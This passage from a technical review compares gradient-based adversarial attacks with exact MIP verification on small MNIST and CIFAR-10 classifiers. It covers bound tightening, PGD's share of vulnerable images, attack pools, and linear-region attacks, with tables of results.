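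MIPVerify also keeps separate values for l and u, whereas some earlier tools used a single number M and assumed only that the input lies between −M and M. If a unit's input lies between −1 and 9, the triangle relaxation with separate bounds allows an output of at most 0.9 when the input is 0 (the true output is 0). With M = 9, it allows 4.5. The single bound is worse still for a unit whose input lies between 2 and 9. That unit is always on and needs no 0-1 variable, but the range from −9 to 9 includes negative inputs, so the unit is treated as unstable.

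When Tjeng and colleagues switched to symmetric bounds, the mean time rose from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds per image, and the solver timed out on 3% of the images. At that rate the test set would have taken about 530 days. The search took 133 of the 4,598 seconds, and computing bounds took the rest, probably because symmetric bounds never determine whether a unit is on or off, so the solver keeps tightening them.

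One must also choose how much computation to spend on each bound. Interval arithmetic is the fastest method. To find the lowest possible input to a unit, it uses the lower bound of every incoming value with a positive weight and the upper bound of every incoming value with a negative weight. This treats the incoming values as if they could vary independently, which is true of pixels but not of units in later layers. Suppose two units both output the same number x, between 0 and 1, and a third unit takes their difference as its input. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. A linear program that includes the earlier layers finds the correct answer, 0, but takes much longer.

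MIPVerify begins with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only where a tighter bound could still help, a method Tjeng and colleagues call progressive bounds tightening. If a unit's input can't be negative, the unit is always on, so once MIPVerify has shown this, tightening the bound further would change nothing. In the first layer it uses interval arithmetic alone, which is already exact there.

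The output layer can be simplified in a similar way. If the highest score one label can reach is below the lowest score another can reach, the first label can never have the top score, so the solver drops it.

After these steps, an average of only 121 ReLUs in the network with 4,804 might be unstable, and the solver could drop 6.6 labels per image. Training made a large difference. A network with the same architecture but trained on PGD examples had 546 possibly unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image, 39 times as long as the first network. A network with just 500 ReLUs, trained by a third method, had 298 that might be unstable. The solver could drop no labels for that network and took 312 seconds per image.

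The budget also affects how hard the problem is to solve. In the network that took 3.52 seconds, which was trained for a budget of 0.1, the number of possibly unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the budget passed 0.102. Even if a solver settles every image at one budget, a slightly larger budget may therefore be harder to solve, and finding the minimum distortion of a robust image requires going beyond the training budget.

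### PGD's share of the vulnerable images

Adversarial error includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack, so one should subtract these to judge the attack. At a budget of 0.1, the network with 4,804 ReLUs misclassified 1.89% of the unperturbed test images. PGD added 2.22 percentage points to this and the solver added 2.49, so PGD found 89% of the images that were correctly classified but vulnerable. At a budget of 0.4, the error without attack was 26.13%. PGD added 13.09 points and the solver 22.85, so PGD found only 57%. Dividing the total errors, 39.22% by 48.98%, would give 80% and overstate PGD's success.

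The table applies this calculation to all of Tjeng and colleagues' results. "Certified" training minimises a proven upper bound on the worst loss within the budget. The LP version gets this bound by relaxing the problem to a linear program, and the SDP version by relaxing it to a semidefinite program. A range in the solver column means that the solver timed out on some images. The lower figure counts only the errors found, and the upper figure also counts every unresolved image as an error.

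| Data | Training | ReLUs | Budget | Error without attack | PGD | Solver | PGD's share of vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certified, LP | 4,804 | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| MNIST | Certified, LP | 4,804 | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| MNIST | Certified, LP | 4,804 | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| MNIST | Certified, LP | 4,804 | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |
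| MNIST | Certified, LP | 48,064 | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 92–93% |
| MNIST | Certified, LP | 48,064 | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 66% |
| MNIST | PGD examples | 400 | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |
| MNIST | PGD examples | 4,804 | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 50–97% |
| MNIST | Certified, SDP | 500 | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 28–72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified, LP | 6,244 | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 82–85% |
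| CIFAR-10 | Certified, LP | 107,496 | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 77–82% |

The solver found an example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, so the gap between them consists entirely of PGD's misses.

On the 4,804-ReLU architecture, the share of vulnerable images that PGD found fell from 89% to 57% as the budget grew. This decline may come from the networks as much as from the budgets, because each row describes a separate network trained for its own budget, and those trained for larger budgets were also less accurate. The effect of network size is also unclear. At a budget of 0.1, PGD found a slightly larger share of the vulnerable images on the network with 48,064 ReLUs than on the one with 4,804, but at 0.3 it found a smaller share.

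The exact figures also show how loose the earlier certificates were. On the 4,804-ReLU networks, the best of them put upper bounds on the adversarial error of 5.82% at a budget of 0.1 and 62.49% at 0.4. These bounds overstated the exact error by 1.44 and 13.51 percentage points, while PGD understated it by 0.27 and 9.76. PGD was closer at both budgets, although its relative advantage was much smaller at 0.4.

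### How strong was the PGD attack?

Tjeng and colleagues do not report how many steps or restarts PGD used in this comparison. They give step counts only for training two networks, 8 for one and 200 for the other, and they mention a single random start only in a separate analysis of PGD's misses. With more restarts or a different step size, PGD might have found adversarial examples for some of the 976 images it missed at 0.4.

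*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports a second set of experiments and does give the settings. They attacked whole test sets with 200 steps of PGD and 10 random restarts, then ran a MIP solver with Tjeng and colleagues' encoding and a limit of ten minutes per image. If the solver timed out, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error. Their verified errors may therefore be too high, so any estimate from them of the share of errors that PGD found is a minimum.

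On MNIST networks trained with a later version of the LP method, PGD found at least 94% of the vulnerable images at a budget of 0.1, 92% at 0.2 and 94% at 0.3. In Tjeng and colleagues' results, the shares were 89%, 82% and 79%. This is a reason to suspect that a stronger PGD would have narrowed the gap in the earlier comparison, but the networks differ, so the attack settings may not explain the difference.

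A stronger attack may not remove the decline at large budgets, however. Gowal and colleagues also trained networks by interval bound propagation, which uses interval arithmetic during training to reduce the worst loss it can't rule out. They tested one of these networks, with an error of 1.66% without attack, at three budgets:

| Budget | PGD, 200 steps and 10 restarts | Verified error, at most | PGD's share of vulnerable images, at least |
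|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.90% | 4.48% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 66% |

Here the network stays the same, so differences between networks can't explain the decline. It could come from time-outs, since the solver may have left more images uncertified as the budget grew.

### Misses near the edge of the budget

For a given network and budget, PGD is more likely to miss a vulnerable image when the image's minimum distortion is close to the budget. Tjeng and colleagues used their solver to find the minimum distortion of each vulnerable MNIST image for the four certified networks with 4,804 ReLUs. They grouped the images by minimum distortion into bins 0.01 wide and ran PGD on each image from one random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached the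 budget.

They explain this through basins of attraction. The basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. With one random start, PGD's chance of success is the fraction of the allowed region that these basins cover. If the nearest adversarial example is close to the original image, the region probably contains many others farther out, and their basins cover much of it. If the nearest one is almost ε away, only a very small part of the region may be adversarial.

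The one-ReLU network described earlier, whose minimum distortion is 0.833, behaves the same way. PGD succeeds from 21% of the starting points in the allowed range at a budget of 0.875, 25% at a budget of 1 and 37.5% at a budget of 2. The classifier and its nearest adversarial example are the same at all three budgets, but a larger budget extends the allowed range further beyond that example.

On the MNIST networks, an image's distance from its nearest adversarial example only partly explains whether PGD succeeded. Among images with the same minimum distortion, well inside the budget, PGD succeeded more often on networks trained for smaller budgets. Training for a large budget, or attacking at one, also made the search harder.

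A single random start also doesn't show how much restarts would help. Suppose PGD succeeds on half the images in a bin. If it has a 50% chance on each image in every run, ten restarts would succeed on nearly all of them. If it always succeeds on half the images and never on the rest, restarts would not help. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that properly estimating PGD's chance of success on each image requires repeated runs, and that their estimate is coarser.

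They also point out that, given this pattern, a network could look robust to PGD at budget ε while remaining vulnerable. This would happen if training pushed as many adversarial examples as possible out to a distance just below ε, which adversarial training against PGD could do unintentionally.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes small networks trained to misclassify particular planted inputs that strong attacks fail to find. A planted input counted as hidden only if neither PGD, with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, nor AutoAttack found it, and 22 of the 26 networks had at least seven hidden inputs. These inputs tended to lie very close to the decision boundary, which fits the pattern in Tjeng and colleagues' results, although being close to the boundary is not quite the same as having a minimum distortion close to ε.

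The planted inputs are meant to catch faulty verifiers. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in the benchmark has a counterexample, so a tool that reports a proof of safety probably has a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still used the benchmark, with a residual network added. The tasks are synthetic, and the networks were built to defeat attacks. The benchmark proves that a network can pass even a very long PGD test without being robust, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such networks.

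### An eight that PGD could not turn into a two

Gowal and colleagues examined one case in which PGD missed a successful attack on a network from ordinary certified training. The image, number 1365 in the MNIST test set, is a handwritten eight. The network was their medium-sized one, with four convolutional layers and two layers of 512 units, trained by interval bound propagation for a budget of 0.1. At that budget, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no perturbation that changed the classification. The MIP solver found one within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a two.

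To see why PGD had failed, they plotted the loss on a plane through the space of images. One axis ran from the original eight towards PGD's best attempt, and the other towards the solver's example. The plot showed two obstacles, which they say often occur together when PGD fails.

The misclassified images in the slice occupy only a corner of the allowed region, which makes them hard for PGD to find. If PGD's steps are too long, it overshoots the corner, lands on an edge after the projection, and overshoots again from there, so it can bounce between the edges indefinitely. Gowal and colleagues note that the step size must shrink enough for PGD to settle in such a corner, and extra steps of the same length may not help.

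The other obstacle is that, over much of the slice, the gradient moves the attack towards PGD's own solution, which the network classifies correctly, and away from the corner where the solver's example lies. Smaller steps would only make PGD follow this gradient more accurately. PGD needs a different starting point, as gradient descent did on some of Carlini and colleagues' digits, but ten random restarts were not enough here.

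The two obstacles therefore require different changes to the attack. The PGD variants in AutoAttack address the overshooting by adjusting their step size automatically. Later researchers built searches to attack the images that PGD misses, partly by finding better starting points.

A slice shows only two directions out of 784, and the gradient may point somewhere useful in the other 782. It also shows only one image, which Gowal and colleagues selected because PGD had failed on it. Such failures were rare at this budget. On their best network at 0.1, PGD found an error of 2.11%, and verification showed that the true error was at most 2.23%, so PGD missed at most 12 vulnerable images in the whole test set.

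### Time-outs and slower solvers

When a solver leaves many images unresolved, a small gap between its success rate and PGD's doesn't show that PGD found most of the vulnerable images. On the 4,804-ReLU network trained on PGD examples, PGD found an error of 4.10% and the solver 4.21%. But the solver reached its 20-minute limit on another 3% of the images without finding an adversarial example or proving that none exists, and PGD had failed on those images too. PGD found 97% of the vulnerable images if none of the unresolved ones is vulnerable, but only 50% if all of them are.

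The problem is worst for the SDP-trained network, although it has just one hidden layer of 500 units. Tjeng and colleagues could establish only that its adversarial error lies between 14.36% and 30.81%, a gap of 1,645 images. The SDP training method's own verifier could certify 372 of the images on which MIPVerify timed out, so combining the two lowers the upper limit to about 27.1%. Even then, PGD could have found anywhere from 32% to 72% of the vulnerable images.

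Many of this network's weights were close to zero. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to exactly zero, and rescaled the rest, the range narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. The error without attack rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. However, this is a new network, so its adversarial error may differ from the original's.

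For other networks, the solver can't give a useful upper limit in the time allowed. Gowal and colleagues got only the trivial limit of 100% for their networks trained ordinarily or on PGD examples. One network trained on PGD examples had an error of 3.73% against PGD at a budget of 0.3, the lowest of any they trained, but its true adversarial error could be anywhere from there to 100%. The exact comparisons with few time-outs come mostly from networks whose training made them easy to verify, and PGD could do better or worse on the rest.

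The comparison also depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues obtained their main results with the commercial solver Gurobi. With the free solver GLPK and a time limit, they found an adversarial error of only 3.50% on the 4,804-ReLU network at a budget of 0.1, less than PGD's 4.11%. Excluding images that the network misclassified without an attack, GLPK found about 65% of the vulnerable images and PGD found 89%. Running PGD first and keeping its examples ensures that the result is no worse than PGD's, because the solver then handles only the images on which PGD failed.

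## Several gradient attacks together against the exact distance

Gradient attacks of different designs tend to get stuck on different images, so running several and keeping the best result should bring the distance closer to the true minimum. Marro and Lombardi tested this by running seven attacks on about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They kept the nearest adversarial example for each image and compared its L-infinity distance with the exact minimum from a MIP solver. The pool's mean distance was 4.09% above the exact one on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. For the best single attack, the excess was 10.9% on MNIST and 6.1% on CIFAR-10.

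### Networks, attacks and solver

The experiment used three architectures per dataset and trained each in three ways, for a total of nine networks per dataset. The first was ordinary training. The second was adversarial training with PGD, at a budget of 0.05 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The third combined PGD training with a penalty on unstable ReLUs and the pruning of small weights, both of which make the networks easier to analyse with the solver.

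These networks are very small, with 1,922 to 79,510 parameters. Five of the six architectures have a single hidden layer of 100 to 1,800 ReLUs, and the sixth has two small convolutional layers. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for networks that classified acceptably and still let the solver finish. With ordinary training, the networks classified 90% to 96% of MNIST digits correctly but only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 pictures. With the ReLU penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 32% to 37%.

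Four of the attacks are new here:

- The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps. It is essentially PGD without the random start.
- DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.
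- Uniform noise changes every pixel at random and uses no gradients, so it serves as a baseline.

FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner complete the pool. FGSM, BIM, PGD and the noise attack all need a fixed budget, so for each image Marro and Lombardi tried budgets that shrank by a quarter at a time, then ran a binary search for the smallest one that worked. Several attacks did not return the closest adversarial example they had found, so Marro and Lombardi changed them to do so. Such details matter because different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results, as *AttackBench* later found.

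The pool also made the problem easier for the solver, MIPVerify. The nearest adversarial example can't be farther away than the closest one in the pool, so the solver could ignore every image beyond that distance. Rounding can make the solver's distances differ slightly from those of the attacks, so Marro and Lombardi set the limit at 1.05 times the pool's distance. If a two-minute run found no adversarial example within that limit, they tried limits of 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the pool's distance. If a run found one but did not prove it was the nearest, they ran the solver again for up to two hours.

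This help does not bias the exact distances towards the attacks. A region that contains any adversarial example must also contain the nearest one, and a completed run proves which example is nearest. The attacks also provided a check on the solver, because an example closer than the supposed minimum would have exposed an error, and no attack found one.

### How close the pool came

The table gives the pool's excess over the exact mean distance for each of the 18 networks.

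| Architecture | Parameters | Ordinary training | PGD training | PGD training with ReLU penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.51% | 2.48% | 2.14% |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.38% | 4.34% | 4.80% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.52% | 8.76% | 4.84% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.62% | 4.42% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.44% | 3.17% | 1.38% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.11% | 3.10% | 2.35% |

For all six architectures, the excess was larger after PGD training than after ordinary training. Marro's earlier thesis on the same experiment, *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (2022), suggests that adversarial training may make it harder to estimate a network's robustness with attacks. Carlini and colleagues found no such effect in 2017, but they compared only one pair of networks. The effect on testing a defence is small here, since even on MNIST C, where the difference was greatest, using the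 pool alone would have overstated the gain in distance from PGD training by only about 4%.

The table is weak evidence of how the excess changes as networks grow. MNIST network A has the most parameters and the smallest excess of the MNIST networks, but nearly all its parameters connect pixels to a single layer of 100 ReLUs. On MNIST the excess rises with the number of ReLUs, which is 100 in A, 256 in B and 288 in C. On CIFAR-10, however, network A has 1,800 ReLUs and B has 980, and the average excess is about 2% for both. MNIST A is also fully connected, while the other networks are convolutional, so the pattern on MNIST may have another cause.

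Marro and Lombardi also found that the pool came within 1/255 of the exact distance, which is one step in an 8-bit image, for 79.8% of MNIST images and 98.4% of CIFAR-10 images. This is a looser standard on CIFAR-10, where the exact distances are only a few steps long. FGSM alone overestimated the distance by 32% on CIFAR-10 but still came within 1/255 for 69% of the images, while PGD alone overestimated it by only 11% on MNIST but came within 1/255 for just 52%. PGD training pushes adversarial examples farther away, so the same percentage error covers more steps. On the PGD-trained MNIST C, even the whole pool came within 1/255 for only 49% of the images.

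### Which attacks carry the pool

The next table shows how far each attack was above the exact distance on its own, and how far the pool was above it without that attack. All figures are for the slower of two groups of settings, the one Marro and Lombardi call "strong".

| Attack | MNIST, alone | MNIST, pool without it | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, pool without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 4.35% | 20.0% | 2.21% |
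| PGD | 11.0% | 4.26% | 19.4% | 2.50% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 4.65% | 10.7% | 3.83% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 6.76% | 509% | 2.54% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 4.33% | 6.1% | 4.02% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 4.09% | 31.8% | 2.21% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 4.09% | 1,207% | 2.21% |
| None removed | | 4.09% | | 2.21% |

(On CIFAR-10, BIM found adversarial examples for only 92% of the images, so its average leaves out the failures.)

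An attack improves the pool only on images where it gets closer than all the others, so its own average is a poor guide to its value. Brendel-Bethge ranks fourth on MNIST, but removing it raises the pool's excess the most, from 4.09% to 6.76%. It came within 1/255 of the exact distance on 59% of MNIST images, more than any other single attack. Its results on the rest were bad enough to worsen its average, but they don't affect the pool because another attack gets closer on those images.

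Removing FGSM from the set of attacks leaves the results unchanged to two decimal places. BIM starts in the same direction as FGSM but can adjust its direction after every step, so FGSM gets closer on few images.

BIM and PGD also look nearly dispensable, but this is because they search in almost the same way, so each can replace the other. Removing them one at a time therefore can't show what the pool would lose without both. A pool of only Brendel-Bethge, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and PGD overestimated the distance by 4.36% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as all seven attacks. Marro and Lombardi conclude that the choice of attacks matters more than their number, at least for how consistent the estimates are.

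DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but came fifth on MNIST. Its linear approximation is probably more accurate over the short distances on CIFAR-10. Someone who runs only one attack doesn't know in advance whether it suits the network, and its error could be much larger than the pool's 4% or 2%. Carlini-Wagner alone, the attack used in the 2017 measurement on 90 cases, overestimated the distance by 17.5% on these MNIST networks.

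### More computation did not always help

Marro and Lombardi repeated the attacks with faster settings, which they call "balanced". Most attacks took 100 or 200 steps per run instead of thousands. The pool's excess rose slightly on MNIST, from 4.09% to 4.65%, and fell on CIFAR-10, from 2.21% to 2.04%. From these results they conjecture that more computation does not necessarily make the attacks' estimates more predictable, though they say this needs further tests.

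The CIFAR-10 result looks more like the effect of a badly chosen setting than evidence that computation doesn't matter. The strong settings gave the Brendel-Bethge attack 5,000 steps instead of 200 but made its initial step size 100 times smaller. Both versions also shrank the step size by a quarter every 50 steps. This attack starts far from the original image, so with the strong settings it probably almost stopped moving before it got close. On its own, the distance it found was 509% too large with the strong settings and 51% too large with the fast ones.

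The results without Brendel-Bethge support this explanation. Together, the other six attacks overestimated the exact distance on CIFAR-10 by 2.54% with the strong settings and 4.08% with the fast ones, so the extra computation helped them. Brendel-Bethge's failure with the strong settings barely shows in the full pool's results, because the other attacks compensated for it. A pool therefore offers some protection against poor settings. These are easy to choose by accident, even after the roughly three months that Marro and Lombardi spent tuning the strong settings by hand.

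Some attacks are useful even with very little computation. In separate tests that limited calls to the network, DeepFool gave adequate distances after very few calls. *Adversarial Frontiers*, which builds pools for much larger networks, also assigns some attacks only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because longer runs rarely find anything closer.

The strong experiment took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, while the fast attacks took about eight hours on one desktop with a six-core processor and a consumer graphics card. With 18 networks and about 2,300 images for each, the strong experiment took roughly 1.1 core-hours per image and network, and the fast attacks took 0.7 seconds. But the 45,000 core-hours include the solver, the strong attacks and test runs, so the 1.1 core-hours are not the computing time for an exact answer alone.

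### A predictable overestimate and a small one

Suppose every image's nearest adversarial example is at the same distance. One attack always returns a distance 10% too large. Another is exact on nine images out of ten and returns twice the true distance on the tenth. Both overestimate the distance by 10% on average. Dividing by 1.1 corrects the first attack's result on every image, but no single factor does this for the second.

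Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line to predict the exact distance from the pool's distance. On average, the line accounted for 99.2% of the variation in exact distances on MNIST (an R-squared of 0.992) and 99.7% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, this leaves a typical error of about 9% of the standard deviation of the exact distances (the square root of 1 − 0.992).

A single attack can greatly overestimate the exact distance and still do so predictably. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise returned distances about 13 times too large, but its R-squared was 0.910, close to the 0.926 of Carlini-Wagner, whose distances were only 10.7% too large. On MNIST, Brendel-Bethge had a smaller average excess than DeepFool but was less predictable, with an R-squared of 0.812 against 0.923.

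Marro and Lombardi care about predictability because they propose a defence, Counter-Attack, that relies on it. When an image arrives, the system attacks it to estimate the distance to the nearest image that the network would label differently, and flags the input if that distance is within the budget. A person or a slower, more robust model can then examine it. The system needs an accurate distance but not the adversarial example itself, so an attack that overestimates the distance by a large but predictable amount would do.

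To make the correction deliberately cautious, Marro and Lombardi also fitted lines that should lie above the exact distance for only 1% of images and below it for the other 99%. They fitted each line on four-fifths of the images and tested it on the rest. Across 18 networks and two groups of settings, the line exceeded the exact distance for between 0.9% and 1.3% of test images in 35 of the 36 cases. In the remaining case, CIFAR-10 A with the ReLU penalty and the fast attacks, it did so for an average of 4.1%.

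Lines meant to lie above the exact distance for 99% of images were less reliable, and on one MNIST network they lay above it for only 90%. Such errors make a network look less robust than it is, so they are more likely to result in false alarms than in missed weaknesses.

The corrected distance is still an estimate, not a certificate. Fitting the line requires exact distances for the same network, which the solver can't compute if the network is too large. Borrowing the correction from a smaller network would be risky, since the excess ranged from 0.26% to 8.76% even among these 18 networks. The tests also used ordinary images from the two datasets. An attacker who knew about the correction could look for inputs on which the pool overestimates the distance by more than usual, and Marro acknowledges that a correction fitted to data offers no theoretical guarantee against this.

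### Images without an exact answer

All these averages exclude images for which the solver did not prove it had found the nearest adversarial example. Marro and Lombardi report that these made up 11.95% of the images for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10, averaged over the networks. The share varied widely between networks. The solver finished on every image for all three versions of CIFAR-10 C, but on only 56% for CIFAR-10 B with ordinary training and 59% with PGD training.

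The missing images may well be ones on which the pool did worse. The solver's search region depended on the pool's distance, so a large overestimate enlarged the region and made the solver more likely to run out of time. If the pool's distances were 20% too large on average for the missing 44% of images on CIFAR-10 B with ordinary training, its excess on that network would be about 9.5% instead of 1.44%. The 20% is only an illustration, as the true figure is unknown.

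It is also unclear how many images are missing. Marro's thesis reports the same excess as the later paper for every network, to two decimal places, but reports that the solver failed on only 4.38% of MNIST images and 1.56% of CIFAR-10 images. For CIFAR-10 B with ordinary training, the thesis gives the share of images on which the solver finished as 98.55%, and the later paper gives it as 56.32%. Leaving out different images would almost certainly have changed the averages, so at least one set of counts is probably wrong. If the thesis's counts are right, too few images are missing to affect the results much.

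The networks' low accuracy is a more lasting limitation. The smallest excess, 0.26%, comes from a CIFAR-10 network that classifies only 33% of images correctly, so it is little evidence of how a pool would perform on an accurate classifier. A network this inaccurate may have a simpler decision boundary than an accurate one, which would make it easier for gradient attacks to search. The distances are still meaningful for misclassified images, because Marro and Lombardi measure the distance to any change in the network's answer, right or wrong.

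### The UG100 dataset

In *UG100 Dataset*, Marro and Lombardi (2022) published the adversarial examples from the seven attacks and the solver. The release also contains the distance each attack reached, the solver's upper and lower bounds, and its solving times. Other researchers can use the bounds to calculate an interval for the pool's error on the images that the averages leave out, instead of guessing at it as above.

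Designers of a new attack can use the dataset to compare its results with proven minimum distances without running the solver again. Marro and Lombardi also suggest using the dataset to study why attacks fall short on particular images, and to train networks on the worst-case examples. The MaRDI portal lists it as *UG100 Dataset* in a catalogue of mathematical research data, but the larger benchmarks that followed, *AttackBench* and *Adversarial Frontiers*, did not adopt it as their standard and instead use the best results from their own pools of attacks.

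That choice lets them include ImageNet classifiers, for which there are no exact distances, but it hides any error that the whole pool shares. On Marro and Lombardi's MNIST networks, an attack that matched the best of the pool on every image would get a perfect score by this standard, even though its distances would be 4% too large on average. A small excess like this can also matter more at a fixed budget, where it can make the attack miss an adversarial example.

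## Images on which strong gradient attacks fail

A pool of gradient attacks can fail on an image that has an adversarial example within the budget, and more restarts may not help if every attack searches by moving through pixel space. Some attacks search instead over which ReLUs are on and off. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested one of these, BaB-Attack, on six small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The test used 3,200 images (counting an image once for each network) that a verifier had failed to certify and on which AutoAttack and two versions of PGD with 500 restarts each had also failed. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of them, and a plain MIP solver did so for 56. The standard attacks had already succeeded on 13,430 images on the same networks.

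### The best attack within one pattern

A ReLU network is linear on each region of images that share an on-off pattern. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, used this to solve the minimum-norm problem one region at a time. Within a region, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class is a linear function w · z + b of the image z. The nearest adversarial example of that class in the region is the solution of

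minimise ‖z − x‖ subject to w · z + b ≥ 0, with z in the region and every pixel between 0 and 1

The region is defined by linear inequalities, one for each ReLU, that keep its input on the required side of zero. This makes the problem a linear program for L1 and L-infinity, and a convex quadratic program for L2. A solver finds the true minimum of either, so the search within one region needs no step size and can't get stuck in a local minimum.

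Solving the problem for every region would give an exact answer, but there are far too many regions, so Croce and Hein check at most 1,531 per image. They start from an example found by DeepFool, pick random points near the best examples so far, and solve the region around each point. Part of the search stays close to the best example, while the rest searches near ten examples that may be up to 1.5 times as far away, in case the best one lies in a poor area.

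Stepping from each region into the next one along the decision boundary is usually impractical. The best point in a region usually lies where several of its walls meet, and too many regions touch such a point to check them all.

Croce and Hein first compared their linear-region attack with a MIP solver on two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden units. The attack found the nearest adversarial example in L2 distance for all 50 test images. Carlini-Wagner's examples were on average 2.7% farther away than the nearest one on one network and 6.9% on the other, and about 45% farther in the worst case on each. The linear-region attack took about two seconds per image or less, while Croce and Hein's own implementation of the MIP solver took more than 1,000 seconds.

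They then attacked 18 fully connected networks that were too large for the solver, with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 units. The table shows how much farther from the original images Carlini-Wagner's L2 examples were, on average, than those of the linear-region attack. GTS is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Data | Training | 1 hidden layer | 5 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
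| MNIST | Ordinary | 2.9% | 2.1% | −1.1% |
| MNIST | PGD examples | 6.6% | 1.3% | −0.3% |
| GTS | Ordinary | 6.4% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| GTS | PGD examples | 6.5% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 9.0% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD examples | 8.0% | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Croce and Hein claim an improvement in 17 of the 18 experiments, although the average distance improved in only 16. They count the MNIST network with an average improvement of −0.3% as a success because Carlini-Wagner found no adversarial example for 61 of the 500 images, and the average leaves those images out.

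In five of the six rows, the linear-region attack's advantage over Carlini-Wagner shrinks with each increase in depth. This could mean that 1,531 regions are too few for a deep network. But Croce and Hein also searched for only one wrong class per image on the deeper networks, so depth may not be the cause. Without exact distances, we also cannot tell whether the linear-region attack got worse or Carlini-Wagner got better.

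The linear-region attack can also return an adversarial example much farther from the original image than necessary. On one image, Carlini-Wagner found an example at 27% of the linear-region attack's distance. Croce and Hein took 79 images from a single-layer MNIST network on which Carlini-Wagner had been more than 5% closer, and ran their attack six more times, starting each run from the previous result. Their attack then had a closer example than Carlini-Wagner on 24 of the images.

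### An MNIST network that looked robust

The 2018 attack could handle only fully connected networks. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended it to convolutional and residual networks with up to 2.9 million units. The new version runs the solver on a graphics card, which makes it about 1,000 times faster, and replaces the stored list of inequalities with forward and backward passes through the network. The solver also stops searching a region once a lower bound shows that the region contains no adversarial example closer than the best found so far. Because the solver stops at moderate accuracy, the new version is approximate even within one region.

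Croce and colleagues found the largest differences when they attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network in the L2 norm. The network had been trained against L-infinity PGD, not L2 attacks. The table gives its accuracy on the first 500 test images under each attack, compared with 98.4% without an attack. The last column comes from a later gradient attack on the same images.

| L2 budget | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 steps | Linear regions | FAB, 100 restarts |
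|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% | 65.4% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 46.8% | 0% | 0% |

At an L2 budget of 2, PGD with 10,000 restarts failed on more than half the images, but the linear-region attack succeeded on nearly all of them. In a test with only PGD and Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity training would have appeared to improve L2 robustness greatly. Under the linear-region attack, the gain was much smaller. At a budget of 1.5, an ordinarily trained network kept 7.8% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained network kept 25.8%.

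Such large errors were not typical. On CIFAR-10 networks with about 375,000 units, Carlini-Wagner was slightly better on average than the linear-region attack. Neither was ever more than 2 percentage points behind the best result, but PGD was up to 20 points behind. On a network with 2.9 million units, PGD with 1,000 restarts stayed within 3 points of the linear-region attack, though the test covered only 100 images. Croce and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks are less robust, so even weak attacks can find good adversarial examples.

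Using gradients did not in itself cause the errors on the MNIST network. FAB, a gradient attack introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), beat the linear-region attack there. At a budget of 1.5, FAB left only 61 of the 500 images correctly classified, compared with 129 for the linear-region attack.

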